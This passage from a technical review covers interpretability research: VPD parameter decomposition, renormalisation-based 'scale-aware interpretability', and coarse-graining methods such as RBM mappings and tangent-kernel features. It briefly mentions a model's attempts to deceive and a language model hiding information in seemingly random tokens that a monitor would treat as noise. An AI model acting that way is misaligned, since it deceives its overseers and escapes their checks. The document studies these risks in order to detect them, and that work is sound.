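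SPD once appeared to split pieces when the importance penalty was too strong. When announcing VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues traced this to a mathematical error that allowed negative importances.

### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues tested VPD on a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights, trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. They left the input and output embeddings alone and split the other 24 matrices, with about 28 million weights, into 38,912 pieces. By the end of training, 9,972 pieces were still in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them, or about 2 per cent, for each token.

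The table shows how well the model predicts new text under different masks, with Δ removed. The last column shows what fraction of the original training run the model took to reach the same loss.

| Version | Validation loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces fully on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
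| Importances used as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

VPD's pieces add up to almost exactly the original model, but an explanation would use only the pieces each token needs. With only those pieces, the model performs about as well as one trained with 8 to 12 per cent of the original compute. The equivalent figure for GPT-4 was about 10 per cent with a 16-million-latent SAE at a single layer. The comparison favours VPD because it decomposed nearly the whole model at once, but it assumes that both models used their training compute about equally efficiently.

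To check for splitting, the researchers repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many pieces. Across this eightfold range, the number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. This count was stricter than the one that gave 9,972. Sparsity and accuracy also barely changed. By contrast, the number of transcoder latents in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size.

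A second check is less convincing. The researchers counted two units as a match if the directions they write had a cosine similarity above 0.5. In a small set of transcoders, 57.0 per cent of latents had more than one match in a larger set. The figure for VPD pieces, comparing the smallest and largest runs, was 2.7 per cent. But VPD pieces rarely match closely even between runs of the same size with different random seeds, where the average similarity between a piece's write direction and its closest counterpart was only 0.48. Few pieces could therefore have two matches above 0.5, whether or not they had split.

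The disagreement between seeds is itself a weakness. The average similarity between whole pieces, with the read and write directions combined, was 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training, so the runs share some structure. Transcoders trained in the usual way, to match each layer's output, reached 0.81 for per-layer versions and 0.61 for cross-layer versions. Training them on the model's final output instead reduced these figures to 0.44 and 0.35. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have a range of equally good decompositions. If so, its pieces can't be uniquely identified, even if each decomposition describes the network correctly.

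### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also replaced all four MLPs at once with either the VPD pieces each token needed or transcoders trained in the standard way. VPD damaged the predictions less for the same number of active units, whether counted per module or per MLP, and for the same total number of weights in the active units.

The comparison was uneven because VPD was trained on the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained on the output of each layer. The researchers therefore trained new transcoders on the final output, using as input either clean activations from the original model or activations that contained the errors of earlier transcoders. The table gives the increase in prediction loss for per-layer transcoders and VPD.

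| Method | Tested on clean inputs | Tested on inputs with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | 0.18 at best | about 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on inputs with errors | about 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The best transcoders match or beat VPD when tested the way they were trained, but fail badly in the other test. Those trained on inputs with errors had learned to compensate for one another's mistakes instead of each reproducing its own MLP. VPD gives similar results in both tests. This stability is useful for interventions, because changing one layer also gives later layers unfamiliar inputs.

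To measure interpretability, the researchers showed a language model several texts on which a unit is active and one on which it isn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. VPD pieces scored about as well as standard transcoder latents and better than transcoder latents trained on the final output. VPD's score ignores importances below 0.1, and without that cutoff it was much lower. The researchers justified the cutoff by pointing out that it raises the prediction loss by only about 0.01.

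### Attention spread across heads

Transcoders replace MLPs and don't decompose attention, but VPD can split the attention matrices like any other weight matrices. An attention head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each token it can look back to, and attends most to the tokens whose keys best match the query. Each head has its own section of the query and key matrices. A rank-one piece can span several of these sections, and nearly all the pieces in the layer examined did.

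One query piece in the second layer is important on 96.7 per cent of tokens, and one key piece on 99.8 per cent. Together they direct attention towards recent tokens in several heads. When the researchers ablated the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head where it had been high. Ablating any other query piece made no visible difference. Because the mechanism spans several heads, studying one head at a time would have revealed only part of it.

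Another query piece can be active without being important. It responds strongly to most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, but is usually important only after words like "it" or "there", as in "there is". After "she", the keys contain little for the query to match, so the piece hardly changes where the model attends.

A mechanism can involve pieces from several matrices, so Bushnaq and colleagues also developed a method for grouping pieces that tend to be important at the same tokens. They rarely used these groups in their analysis and didn't tune the method carefully. The method also compares importances only at the same token, so it can miss mechanisms whose query and key pieces work at different positions.

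### Circuits that hold up under adversarial masks

The researchers then used the pieces to trace individual predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the smallest set of pieces that would preserve this prediction, first using only the importances as masks, then adding random and adversarial masks.

The first search found six pieces, which form two plausible paths. Four carry the information that "princess" is female to the position of "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and favour a pronoun after it. With only these six pieces on, the probability of "her" was 0.895, higher than in the full model. The same six predicted "her" after "The lady lost". But when an optimiser chose masks for the remaining pieces, the probability of "her" dropped below 0.0005.

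The second search kept 150 pieces. Under adversarial masks, these still gave "her" a probability of 0.443, so even the larger set misses something that matters. Most of the extra pieces presumably suppress other answers, which the six-piece circuit could ignore because it had switched off the parts of the model that produce them. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same problem in most other methods for finding small circuits, since those methods don't test their circuits against adversarial masks.

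Similar prompts gave overlapping circuits. The circuit for "The princess lost" had 150 pieces, and 95 of them also appeared at the same position in the circuit for "The prince lost", where the model predicts "his". When the researchers ran the princess prompt with only the six most basic pieces from the prince circuit, the model predicted "his". This suggests that the model predicts "his" by default and predicts "her" only when there is evidence for it.

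These graphs show how strongly one piece influences another on a particular prompt, but not the function that connects them. VPD rewards using few pieces, but even a few pieces can interact in complicated ways through the nonlinear functions. Bushnaq and colleagues found early signs that the interactions in the MLPs are fairly simple, but they have no general measure of how simple a piece's computation is.

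### Editing the model by hand

If a piece is selective, a researcher should be able to change one behaviour by editing it. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to turn every emoticon into a surprised face, such as ":o". They picked a piece in the third layer that is important on the first character of emoticons and has little or no activity elsewhere, because making "o" more likely after every colon would have damaged ordinary text. They kept the direction the piece reads and replaced the direction it writes with one that favours the letter "o".

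The edit worked, and the researchers compared its side effects with those of LoRA, a standard method for fine-tuning a model with a small number of extra weights. LoRA trained on 10 examples had fewer side effects than the edit on the text around emoticons but more across the whole dataset. With 947 examples, LoRA had fewer in both places. The hand edit could therefore be useful when examples are scarce. But Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose this task because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted to emoticons. The result is therefore weak evidence of how selective the other pieces are.

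### How much robustness is enough

VPD does much worse on the condition it was designed to meet. Bushnaq and colleagues used an optimiser to search for harmful masks on a batch of 128 texts. The masks could change only the parts that VPD treats as at least partly removable.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
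| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. Ablating some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces therefore makes the model's predictions far worse than if it ignored the text. The decomposition doesn't strictly satisfy any-combination ablatability.

Complete robustness isn't the goal, since an optimiser can exploit the noise from unused parts. To limit this, Bushnaq and colleagues made the optimiser use the same values of r for every text in the batch. Noise in one text should be unrelated to noise in another, so a mask that does damage across the batch should indicate a systematic flaw. By that reasoning, the collapse at 160 steps points to such a flaw, although with so many values to adjust, the optimiser may still have exploited the noise in these particular 128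 texts.

A similar difficulty arises in a one-layer model described in the online journal Transformer Circuits Thread. The researchers could separate the paths that contributed to completing the word "acetylcholine", but could not tell which weights were useful to the model and which only added noise that it tolerated.

Bushnaq and colleagues would judge a decomposition by realistic ablations, such as removing the pieces that matter for biology. That set is unlikely to match the noise in an unrelated text, and if it did, the edited model would go wrong only on that text. If the decomposition had a systematic flaw, however, the same edit could change the output on many subjects. Random masks raise the loss only from 2.71 to 2.84, but removing every piece related to biology isn't a random choice. Bushnaq and colleagues also don't know whether this decomposition is robust enough to combine explanations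 of single inputs into an explanation of the whole model.

### Frequent mechanisms and larger models

In the online discussion of VPD, one reader objected that the method depends on each piece mattering for only a small share of tokens, while the mechanisms of most concern, such as those behind a model's attempts to deceive, might operate on a large share. One of the researchers replied that VPD can find a mechanism that is almost always in use, as the pieces for recent tokens show. He conceded that it would have trouble separating many mechanisms in the same layer if every token used all of them. He said it could in theory separate two common mechanisms that aren't always in use together, but he didn't know whether training would do so.

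An outside test by Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, gives reason to doubt the announcement's claim that parameter decomposition is "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". They applied VPD to one weight matrix in each of three larger models and compared it with their own method, ASPD. They used the odd-one-out test, in which guessing scores 0.20, and a test of how selective edits are. In the editing test, they chose latents from a separate SAE, deleted the weight pieces that affected them most, and compared the change in those latents with the change in all the others. A score of 1 means the edit was no more selective than deleting random pieces.

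| Test and method | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd one out, VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Odd one out, ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Editing one latent, VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Editing one latent, ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |

ASPD uses a sparse code like an SAE's, but each latent also switches one weight piece on or off. It trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's own output, while VPD learns from errors that pass back through all the later layers. Cao and colleagues think this explains the difference in results, but adding the same local loss to VPD raised its odd-one-out scores only to 0.25 and 0.24 on the two larger models and didn't make its edits reliably better than random ones.

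ASPD also lacks much of what distinguishes VPD. Its pieces don't have to add up to the original weights or remain removable in any combination, because Cao and colleagues found that such requirements had mixed or negative effects. This makes ASPD similar to a transcoder, which they show is a special case of their framework. The editing test may favour ASPD, because the test measures side effects on SAE latents and ASPD learns its pieces together with an SAE-like code.

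VPD's poor scores could be partly due to its settings. Cao and colleagues used the same loss weights for VPD on all three models, but Bushnaq and colleagues say that the importance penalty and the learning rates usually need extensive tuning for each new model. Cao and colleagues tested whether weak importances caused the poor scores by ignoring those below 0.1, but VPD still scored close to chance on the two larger models.

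## Renormalisation and the separation of scales

SAEs, transcoders and parameter decomposition all look for a network's individual parts. Physicists who study a magnet or a gas already know its parts, but there are too many to track, so they replace the parts with fewer summary variables and work out which properties of the system still matter. Renormalisation means doing this repeatedly. Some researchers hope to use it to find summaries of a neural network that screen off the details, which is what causal separability means here.

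One round of renormalisation has two steps. The first, coarse-graining, replaces many fine variables with fewer coarse ones and averages over the details that the coarse ones don't determine. The second, rescaling, puts the new description in the same form as the old one so that we can compare them. Each round describes the system at a larger scale and changes the strengths of the interactions, called couplings. Quantities that grow from round to round are called relevant, those that shrink are irrelevant, and those that stay the same are marginal. Over many rounds, whether a quantity grows or shrinks matters more than its initial size. A quantity that starts at 0.001 and doubles every round passes 1 after ten rounds, while one that starts at 1 and halves every round falls below 0.001.

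### A chain of magnetic spins

The one-dimensional Ising model, a standard model of a magnet, is simple enough to work out exactly. It is a row of spins, each pointing up (+1) or down (−1), and each spin interacts only with its two neighbours. The probability of an arrangement is proportional to

exp(K s₁s₂ + K s₂s₃ + K s₃s₄ + …)

where K is the coupling. If K = 1, two neighbours are e², or about 7.4, times as likely to match as to differ.

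Singh and Singh (2024), in *Real Space Renormalization Group for One-Dimensional Ising Chains*, coarse-grain the chain by removing every second spin. Take three spins and add up the weights for both values of the middle one. The total weight is

exp(2K) + exp(−2K) if s₁ and s₃ match

2 if they differ

For K = 1 these weights are 7.52 and 2, so the outer spins are 3.76 times as likely to match as to differ. A direct coupling K′ between them would give a ratio of exp(2K′), so K′ = ½ ln 3.76, or about 0.66. In general,

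tanh K′ = (tanh K)²

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as K grows. The new chain has the same form as the old one, with half as many spins and a weaker coupling. Rescaling takes no extra work because the remaining spins still have the values +1 and −1.

| Rounds | Original distance between neighbours | Coupling | Chance that neighbours match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 88% |
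| 1 | 2 | 0.66 | 79% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.35 | 67% |
| 3 | 8 | 0.11 | 56% |
| 4 | 16 | 0.01 | 51% |

Since tanh K is less than 1 for any finite coupling K, squaring it repeatedly brings the coupling towards zero. Spins that are far enough apart are therefore practically independent, however strongly neighbours interact, and the chain never becomes magnetised by itself. We can learn this by following only the coupling instead of every spin.

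The MIT lecture notes *Position Space Renormalization Group* add a magnetic field h that pushes every spin upwards. When the coupling K is strong, each round roughly doubles h, because two tightly bound neighbours behave like one spin that the field pushes twice. At K = 1, a field of 0.1 becomes 0.196. At K = 0, the spins are independent and h doesn't change. The same quantity can therefore be relevant at some couplings and marginal at others.

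The calculation is simple because each removed spin interacts only with two kept ones. Once we know the kept spins, the removed spins are independent of each other, and the sum over them splits into one factor per removed spin. At K = 1, a removed spin between two up spins is up with 98 per cent probability, and a removed spin between two that differ is up half the time. The kept spins screen off each removed spin from the rest of the chain, so learning which way it points tells us nothing further about any other spin.

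Two dimensions are much harder. If we remove spins from a square grid in a chessboard pattern, the removed spins are again independent given the kept ones. But removing a spin couples its four neighbours to one another, including pairs that had no direct interaction before. Further rounds create interactions over increasingly long distances. Greenspan and colleagues note that dropping these interactions by hand makes the description simple again, but it then no longer predicts measurements exactly. According to the MIT notes, most approximations of this kind are uncontrolled, meaning that no one has a bound on the error. This is a reason for caution when looking to renormalisation for error bounds, as the proposal for neural networks does.

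### Implicit and explicit renormalisation

Greenspan and colleagues call their proposal scale-aware interpretability. They expect a rich analogy between renormalisation in neural networks and in physics, rather than an exact correspondence. They distinguish implicit renormalisation, the coarse-graining that a network does during training or while processing an input, from explicit renormalisation, the coarse-graining that a researcher applies to the trained network.

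Their clearest example of the implicit kind is the diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. Adding noise destroys textures and edges first and the overall composition later, so the noise level acts as a scale. The relevant features are those that remain predictive across many noise levels. Language models have no built-in scale, but they represent both slow-changing properties of a text, such as its topic or the speaker's identity, and fast-changing ones, such as grammar. One candidate for a scale is therefore the length of text over which a feature stays the same. Another is the size of the patterns of correlation among activations, and the two may differ.

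Clustering neurons, keeping only the largest principal components and training an SAE are all explicit renormalisation schemes. For an SAE, dictionary size serves as a rough scale. Greenspan and colleagues compare feature splitting to the way physical quantities that look identical at low resolution separate at a finer one. For example, a latent for scientists breaks up into latents for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert Mayer.

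The comparison is loose. In the spin chain, the kept spins are a subset of the original spins, so the coarse description is part of the fine one. Researchers usually train SAEs of different sizes separately, so there is no rule for converting the larger code into the smaller one. Absorption also disrupts the hierarchy, as when the general latent for "starts with S" does not activate on "short". Matryoshka SAEs are closer to the spin chain because each smaller dictionary is a subset of the larger ones. But neither type of SAE measures how much the discarded detail affects the output. Greenspan and colleagues suspect that the right scale is more complicated than any single setting such as dictionary size.

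Every scheme also needs a cutoff, the level of detail at which the description stops. A trained network has an implicit cutoff because its size and training limit how much structure in the data it can resolve. An interpretability tool adds an explicit one. Greenspan and colleagues argue that the explicit cutoff should not be finer than the implicit one, or the tool will describe details the network never learned. SAE latents that change from seed to seed and hardly affect predictions may be examples of such details.

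### What a scheme takes in and returns

Greenspan and colleagues specify three inputs for a renormalisation scheme:

- A set of features, in the broad sense of any quantities computed from the network's inputs, weights, activations or gradients.
- A scale and a cutoff, which separate the coarse features from the fine ones.
- One or more outputs to preserve, with a tolerance for error. The output could be accuracy on a task or a measure of some dangerous behaviour.

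The scheme should return a smaller set of features, rank them by how much they contribute to the chosen outputs, and bound the influence of everything it leaves out.

This bound is the central demand, and Greenspan and colleagues call the property it expresses separation of scales. Let c be the coarse features, d the discarded details, and X(c, d) the chosen output. We can write the condition as

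|X(c, d′) − X(c, d)| ≤ ε

for every permitted replacement d′ of the details. Given the coarse features, changes confined to the details may move the output by at most ε.

Suppose X = 3c + 0.1cd, where d ranges from −1 to 1. If c also stays between −1 and 1, changing d moves X by at most 0.2. But if an unusual input pushes c to 50, changing d can move X by 10. The bound therefore has to state which inputs it covers as well as which changes to the details it allows.

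If ε is zero, the details cannot affect the output once the coarse features are fixed, even when a researcher sets the details by hand. The condition resembles any-combination ablatability, since both concern the worst permitted change rather than a typical one. In the earlier example of 1,000 unused parts, ε would have to be at least 5, about 30 times the typical effect of removing parts at random.

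A strict bound of this kind may not be achievable. Greenspan and colleagues describe it as the ideal, but think a probabilistic statement about how fine and coarse features vary together is a reasonable goal. However, they also want protection against rare and potentially catastrophic changes. One of their examples is a language model that hides information in apparently random tokens. A coarse description would treat those tokens as noise, and a probability estimated from ordinary text might be of little use for a model that uses them as a code.

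They also want the property to hold at every level of a hierarchy, so that each coarse description is a sufficient summary of the finer one below it. They call this hierarchical conditional independence. Physicists often achieve this by choosing schemes that keep interactions local, which limits how far a small disturbance can spread.

### Distance and scale in a network

Locality requires a notion of distance, and a network has no obvious one. Two tokens can be close in the text, two inputs can be close if the network treats them similarly, and attention can connect any two tokens directly. One online critic of the proposal argued that full attention is practically designed to resist this kind of analysis, because it mixes information from many scales. The reply was that long-range connections only change the kind of renormalisation needed, and that what counts as long-range depends on how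 we measure distance. Greenspan and colleagues give a physical example in which a smoothing procedure is local in one description of a magnet but not in another, equivalent description.

In magnets, renormalisation can fail when interactions are long-range, but it can still work if short-range interactions dominate. *Absence of renormalization group pathologies in some critical Dyson-Ising ferromagnets* (2020) concerns spin chains in which every pair of spins interacts, with a strength that falls off as a power of the distance. The removed spins also interact with each other, so they aren't independent even when the kept spins are known. For some powers, Van Enter and Le Ny had proved that removing spins at low temperature leaves a chain with no well-defined set of interactions. The 2020 paper proves that the interactions stay well defined after the first round of removing spins in a family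 of modified chains, where the couplings between nearest neighbours are much stronger than the rest. Whether short-range interactions dominate in a transformer is an open question.

Scales in a network may also be too close together. An engineer can design a bridge without quantum mechanics because atoms and bridges differ in size by many orders of magnitude, but researchers know of no comparable gap in networks. *Fruit of Preterition*, an individual researcher's response to the agenda, proposes looking for one by measuring how strongly the parts of a network are coupled, and trusting a coarse description only if there is a clear break between slow, collective patterns and fast, local ones.

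Many real datasets have no such break, because the sizes of their patterns follow a power law. If 10,000 patterns have sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the largest 100 account for only 53 per cent of the total, and the list has no natural cutoff.

However, renormalisation doesn't always need a gap. Singh and Singh recount that Kenneth Wilson used it to work out how magnets behave at the critical point, the temperature at which they are about to become magnetised. Fluctuations of every size occur together there, but the theory is still manageable because only a few quantities grow from round to round while the rest shrink at a predictable rate. A scheme for networks could rely on the same pattern, but someone would have to show that networks follow it. Physicists classify growth and shrinkage most sharply near fixed points, where further rounds leave the couplings unchanged, and Greenspan and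 colleagues see no fundamental reason why networks must have fixed points.

### More than one way to coarse-grain

Even a simple system can allow several valid renormalisation schemes. Singh and Singh consider a chain of spins whose couplings alternate between two strengths. Removing two spins out of every three leaves another alternating chain, so we can repeat the step and follow both couplings. Removing every second spin leaves a chain with only one coupling. Both schemes give the same free energy, from which physicists calculate a system's large-scale properties, but only the first lets us study how the two couplings change.

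Networks offer a much wider choice of scale. *Renormalization Redux*, an earlier post about the same programme, lists three possible scales (the network's width, its depth and some characteristic scale of the data) and says the relationship between them is unclear. *Fruit of Preterition* distinguishes coarse-graining a trained network, moving through it layer by layer, and following it through training. Researchers also disagree about the direction. A network that classifies images seems to go from fine to coarse, since it discards most of the picture to produce a label, but one can also describe training as adding finer structure.

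A field theorist who commented on *Renormalization Redux* pointed out that physicists have to choose a cutoff and justify it before renormalising, for example by arguing that their theory holds only at low energies. He asked what the cutoff is for a network and what justifies it. The reply suggested the ratio of depth to width or the resolution of the data, but acknowledged that nobody yet knows how to combine them.

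Greenspan and colleagues don't expect a single correct scheme, noting that in physics many different schemes lead to the same large-scale theory. This is reassuring for bounding an output, because two schemes can both give valid bounds and a researcher can use the tighter one, but less so for identifying the network's own features, since two schemes might return different ones.

A related criticism is that renormalisation can't be reversed. Many different microscopic systems have the same coarse behaviour, so a coarse description isn't enough to identify the mechanism that produced the behaviour. Supporters reply that they don't intend to reverse the process. That reply is adequate if the goal is a guarantee about behaviour, but it means losing some of the detail that methods such as VPD try to recover.

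Another commenter on *Renormalization Redux* doubted that networks are uniform enough for statistical physics. The commenter imagined giving a physicist chemical measurements from every point in a tiger, and wondered whether the method could identify the animal's cells and tissues or only describe its overall thermodynamics. The reply compared networks to semiconductors, which are regular crystals with scattered impurities. Physicists can treat the nearest impurities individually and the distant ones as statistical noise. Similarly, one could describe a network's behaviour on a given input using a few specific circuits and a statistical background for all the others.

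The same reply suggests modelling whatever an interpretation leaves out as normally distributed noise, instead of just measuring its size. This would be better than ignoring the error, but Greenspan and colleagues list assumptions about normally distributed noise among those that can fail when the inputs change, so an omission that is harmless on ordinary text might matter on unusual prompts.

### Small details with large effects

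A quantity can shrink in every round and still be impossible to ignore. Near the critical point, physicists approximate the energy of a magnet just below its critical temperature by a formula such as

energy = −m² + um⁴

where m is the magnetisation. The energy is lowest when m² = 1/(2u). In theories with more than four dimensions, u shrinks as we coarse-grain, so it counts as irrelevant. But the magnetisation is about 7 when u = 0.01 and about 71 when u = 0.0001, and it has no finite value when u = 0. Physicists call such a quantity dangerously irrelevant.

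Greenspan and colleagues list dangerously irrelevant features as one way a scheme for networks could fail. A simpler version of the problem arises whenever researchers rank features by how much they vary. Suppose that X = c + 100d, where c and d vary independently with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01. The detail d has only a ten-thousandth of the variance of c, but it contributes just as much to the variation in X. A method that discards low-variance directions would remove d. To keep it, a scheme needs to start from a chosen output, here X, and rank features by their effect on that output.

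Choosing that output is itself a problem. A commenter on *Renormalization Redux* argued that nothing inside a network determines which details matter. Next-token prediction, the most obvious candidate, is too detailed, because a digression that eventually returns to the subject changes many predictions but may not matter. People care about a model's effect on the world, but that is hard to measure, and the commenter doubted that anyone who could measure it would still need an elaborate theory.

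Greenspan and colleagues let the researcher choose the outputs and the tolerance. That makes the problem well defined, but a guarantee for one output doesn't extend to others. For example, proving that some details can't affect a model's accuracy in arithmetic wouldn't prove that they can't affect its honesty.

### Which tools exist

Scale-aware interpretability is a research agenda, and Greenspan and colleagues leave the two main tools they propose for future work. The first is a toy model of renormalisation, which would show how features combine and become coarser, much as the toy models of Elhage and colleagues showed how features share dimensions. The second is a general renormalisation tool that would extract features from real networks at an adjustable scale. Greenspan and colleagues hope this second tool will eventually outperform SAEs.

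*Statistical physics for ambitious interpretability*, a report on an April 2026 workshop, mentions a talk on one toy model of renormalisation. In July 2026, the research organisation Principles of Intelligence launched a division to pursue this line of work. According to *Introducing PIRAMID*, the division has teams for theory, tools and data, and has so far assumed that the important structure in a network lies at more than one scale.

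*PIRAMID progress and plans* reports that the teams have built two methods that search for important directions in a network's weights, as well as a sparse transformer architecture with about 130,000 features per layer. They have also released code that generates artificial data with a known hierarchy, in which a tree of hidden variables divides clusters of data points into smaller and smaller groups.

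In a first test with these data, the researchers trained a small network and found that linear probes recovered the hidden variables more accurately from its activations than from the raw input. The advantage was smaller for variables that covered larger parts of the tree, perhaps because the raw input already reveals the coarse structure. The test shows that the network represents the hierarchy, but not that the network uses it. The researchers plan to run interventions next.

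They also plan to compare the known variables with the features that SAEs find, and to publish a benchmark for interpretability tools within a year. The post reports no bound on how much the discarded details of a trained network can change its output.

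## Coarse-graining procedures applied to neural networks

Several procedures coarse-grain a system by looking for summaries that screen off the details. They differ in what a summary must predict, which may be distant parts of the same system, a network's output, or the summary's own future. Researchers have tried most of them only on physical models or small networks.

### The claimed match with deep learning

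Mehta and Schwab (2014), in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, claimed that some deep networks already carry out renormalisation. Their networks are stacks of restricted Boltzmann machines (RBMs). An RBM has a layer of visible binary units, which hold the data, and a layer of hidden binary units. It gives each joint state (v, h) of the visible and hidden units a probability proportional to exp(−E(v, h)), where the energy E depends on the weights between the layers. Training adjusts the weights so that the visible units follow the distribution of the data. The hidden units can then serve as the data for the next RBM in the stack.

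The physicist Leo Kadanoff had coarse-grained magnets in a similar way. He coupled the original spins v to a smaller set of new spins h, then summed over the original ones:

exp(−H′(h)) = Σ_v exp(T(v, h) − H(v))

H is the energy of the original spins v, H′ is the energy of the new spins h, and T couples the two. Mehta and Schwab set T(v, h) = H(v) − E(v, h), so H(v) cancels and leaves Σ_v exp(−E(v, h)). Apart from a constant, this sum is the RBM's distribution over its hidden units, so the hidden units are Kadanoff's coarse spins.

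The match is exact even for an RBM with random weights, because the cancellation works for any E. Training matters for a further condition, that the coarse description preserve the free energy. This holds when the RBM reproduces the data perfectly, which an RBM with few hidden units usually can't do. Such an RBM keeps whatever improves the fit most, which may be a strong local pattern instead of a weaker long-range one.

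Suppose a block contains three spins. The first two always match each other but are unrelated to anything outside the block. The third matches a distant spin 90 per cent of the time. A one-spin summary that copies the first spin determines two of the three but gives no information about the distant spin, while one that copies the third gives 0.53 bits of information about it.

Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, found this problem in a physical model, where the patterns that standard RBM training picked out had nothing in common with those that mattered at long distances. They concluded that standard RBMs don't generally perform renormalisation, contrary to earlier claims. Even so, a later review, *Machine Learning for Quantum Matter* (2020), calls the mapping very influential, and *A Deep Dive into the Connections Between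 the Renormalization Group and Deep Learning in the Ising Model* (2023) still describes the similarities as compelling. Mehta and Schwab's examples were magnets rather than language models, and the identity they derived doesn't show that a trained network keeps the right variables.

### Keeping information about the surroundings

Koch-Janusz and Ringel replaced the RBM's objective with one that rewards long-range information directly. They divide a system into a small block V, its surroundings E, and a buffer between the two that stops purely local correlations from counting. They then look for the summary H of the block that maximises its mutual information with the surroundings:

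I(H; E) = Σ P(H, E) log [P(H, E) / (P(H) P(E))]

If a summary kept all of the block's information about its surroundings, the block and its surroundings would be independent given the summary. A short summary usually keeps only part of that information.

Doing the calculation directly is impractical because the number of possible states grows exponentially with system size. Koch-Janusz and Ringel therefore train one RBM on samples of the block together with its surroundings and another on the block alone. A third network uses both to estimate the mutual information and adjusts the summary to increase it. Koch-Janusz and Ringel then replace every block with its summary and repeat the process on the coarser system, learning a new summary each time.

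In the two-dimensional Ising model, the best one-unit summary of a 2 × 2 block gave all four spins equal weight, which is the block average physicists had previously chosen by hand. The dimer model, in which short links cover a grid so that every point belongs to exactly one link, was a harder case. Its large-scale behaviour depends on variables that resemble electric fields rather than on the links themselves, and the algorithm found these variables from samples alone. When the researchers added tightly coupled pairs of spins unconnected to the links, the algorithm gave those spins zero weight.

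They also ran up to four rounds on a 128 × 128 Ising grid. Samples from below the critical temperature became more ordered with each round, and samples from above it became less ordered. The point where the two groups separated gave the critical temperature to within 1 per cent.

Koch-Janusz and Ringel built the irrelevant spins into the model, so they knew without an intervention that discarding them was harmless. They didn't apply the method to a language model, where they wouldn't have known in advance what was safe to discard. To apply it to one, researchers would have to decide what counts as the surroundings, such as distant tokens or later layers, and estimate mutual information between thousands of continuous numbers. Even a good estimate would describe only ordinary data, so researchers would still have to test the summary with interventions.

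### Features from the tangent kernel

Gradients give more direct information about what affects a network's output. For a network with a single output f, the empirical neural tangent kernel compares the gradients at two inputs:

K(x, x′) = Σ_μ (∂f(x)/∂W_μ)(∂f(x′)/∂W_μ)

The sum runs over all weights W_μ. The kernel measures how much a small training step on x′ would change the output for x. A network with several outputs has one kernel for each pair of outputs.

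Take a network with two weights and three inputs, at which the gradients are (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The kernel is then a table with a row and a column for each input:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Input 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Input 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Its leading eigenvector is (0.71, 0.71, 0), with eigenvalue 2. Since it assigns a number to every input, we can treat it as a candidate feature that the first two inputs share. The second eigenvector, (0, 0, 1), has eigenvalue 1 and is nonzero only for the third input. The last, (0.71, −0.71, 0), has eigenvalue 0 because no small change to the weights can make the outputs for the first two inputs differ. Coarse-graining here means keeping the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues and dropping the rest.

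In very wide networks whose weights barely move during training, the neural tangent kernel (NTK) determines the function the network learns. Ordinary networks don't behave this way, so *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) treats it as a conjecture that the kernel's eigenvectors can identify features, and tests this on three networks.

The first network adds two numbers a and b modulo 29, and researchers already knew that it uses waves of 14 frequencies to do so. The waves in a form a 28-dimensional space, as do those in b, a + b and a − b. The kernel's eigenvalues fell into two groups of 56, each followed by a sharp drop. The first group matched the waves in a and b, and the second matched those in a + b and a − b. The second group's overlap with the waves in a + b was 26.5 out of a possible 28, compared with 1.8 for random directions.

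Only the second group is evidence of learning. The first group already matched before training, because the way the network receives its inputs makes the kernel sensitive to whether two pairs of numbers share an a or a b. The second group's match improved during training, fastest around the time the network began to solve additions that weren't in its training data.

A small transformer trained on the same task used only two frequencies. The leading eigenvectors for four groups of its weights overlapped with the expected waves at those frequencies by 3.86 to 3.97 out of a possible 4.

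The third test used the language model Gemma 3 270M and 1,024 passages of 64 tokens from simple children's stories. Lin calculated 25 leading eigenvectors at each of the model's 18 layers and checked whether any tracked the grammar of the word the model predicted next. For each grammatical feature, Lin chose the best eigenvector on half of the passages and scored it on the other half. The score is the chance that a passage with the feature ranks above one without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

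| Predicted word | Tangent kernel | Principal components |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Verb | 0.968 | 0.934 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |

The kernel did better than principal components of the activations on 13 of the 14 features tested. Part of this lead may come from the choice of features, since they describe the predicted word and only the kernel uses the gradients of the prediction. Lin did not compare the kernel with sparse autoencoders, since 65,000 tokens are probably too few to train one.

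Lin describes the results as correlational. They don't show that an intervention based on the eigenvectors would change the model's behaviour, or that the discarded eigenvectors are unimportant.

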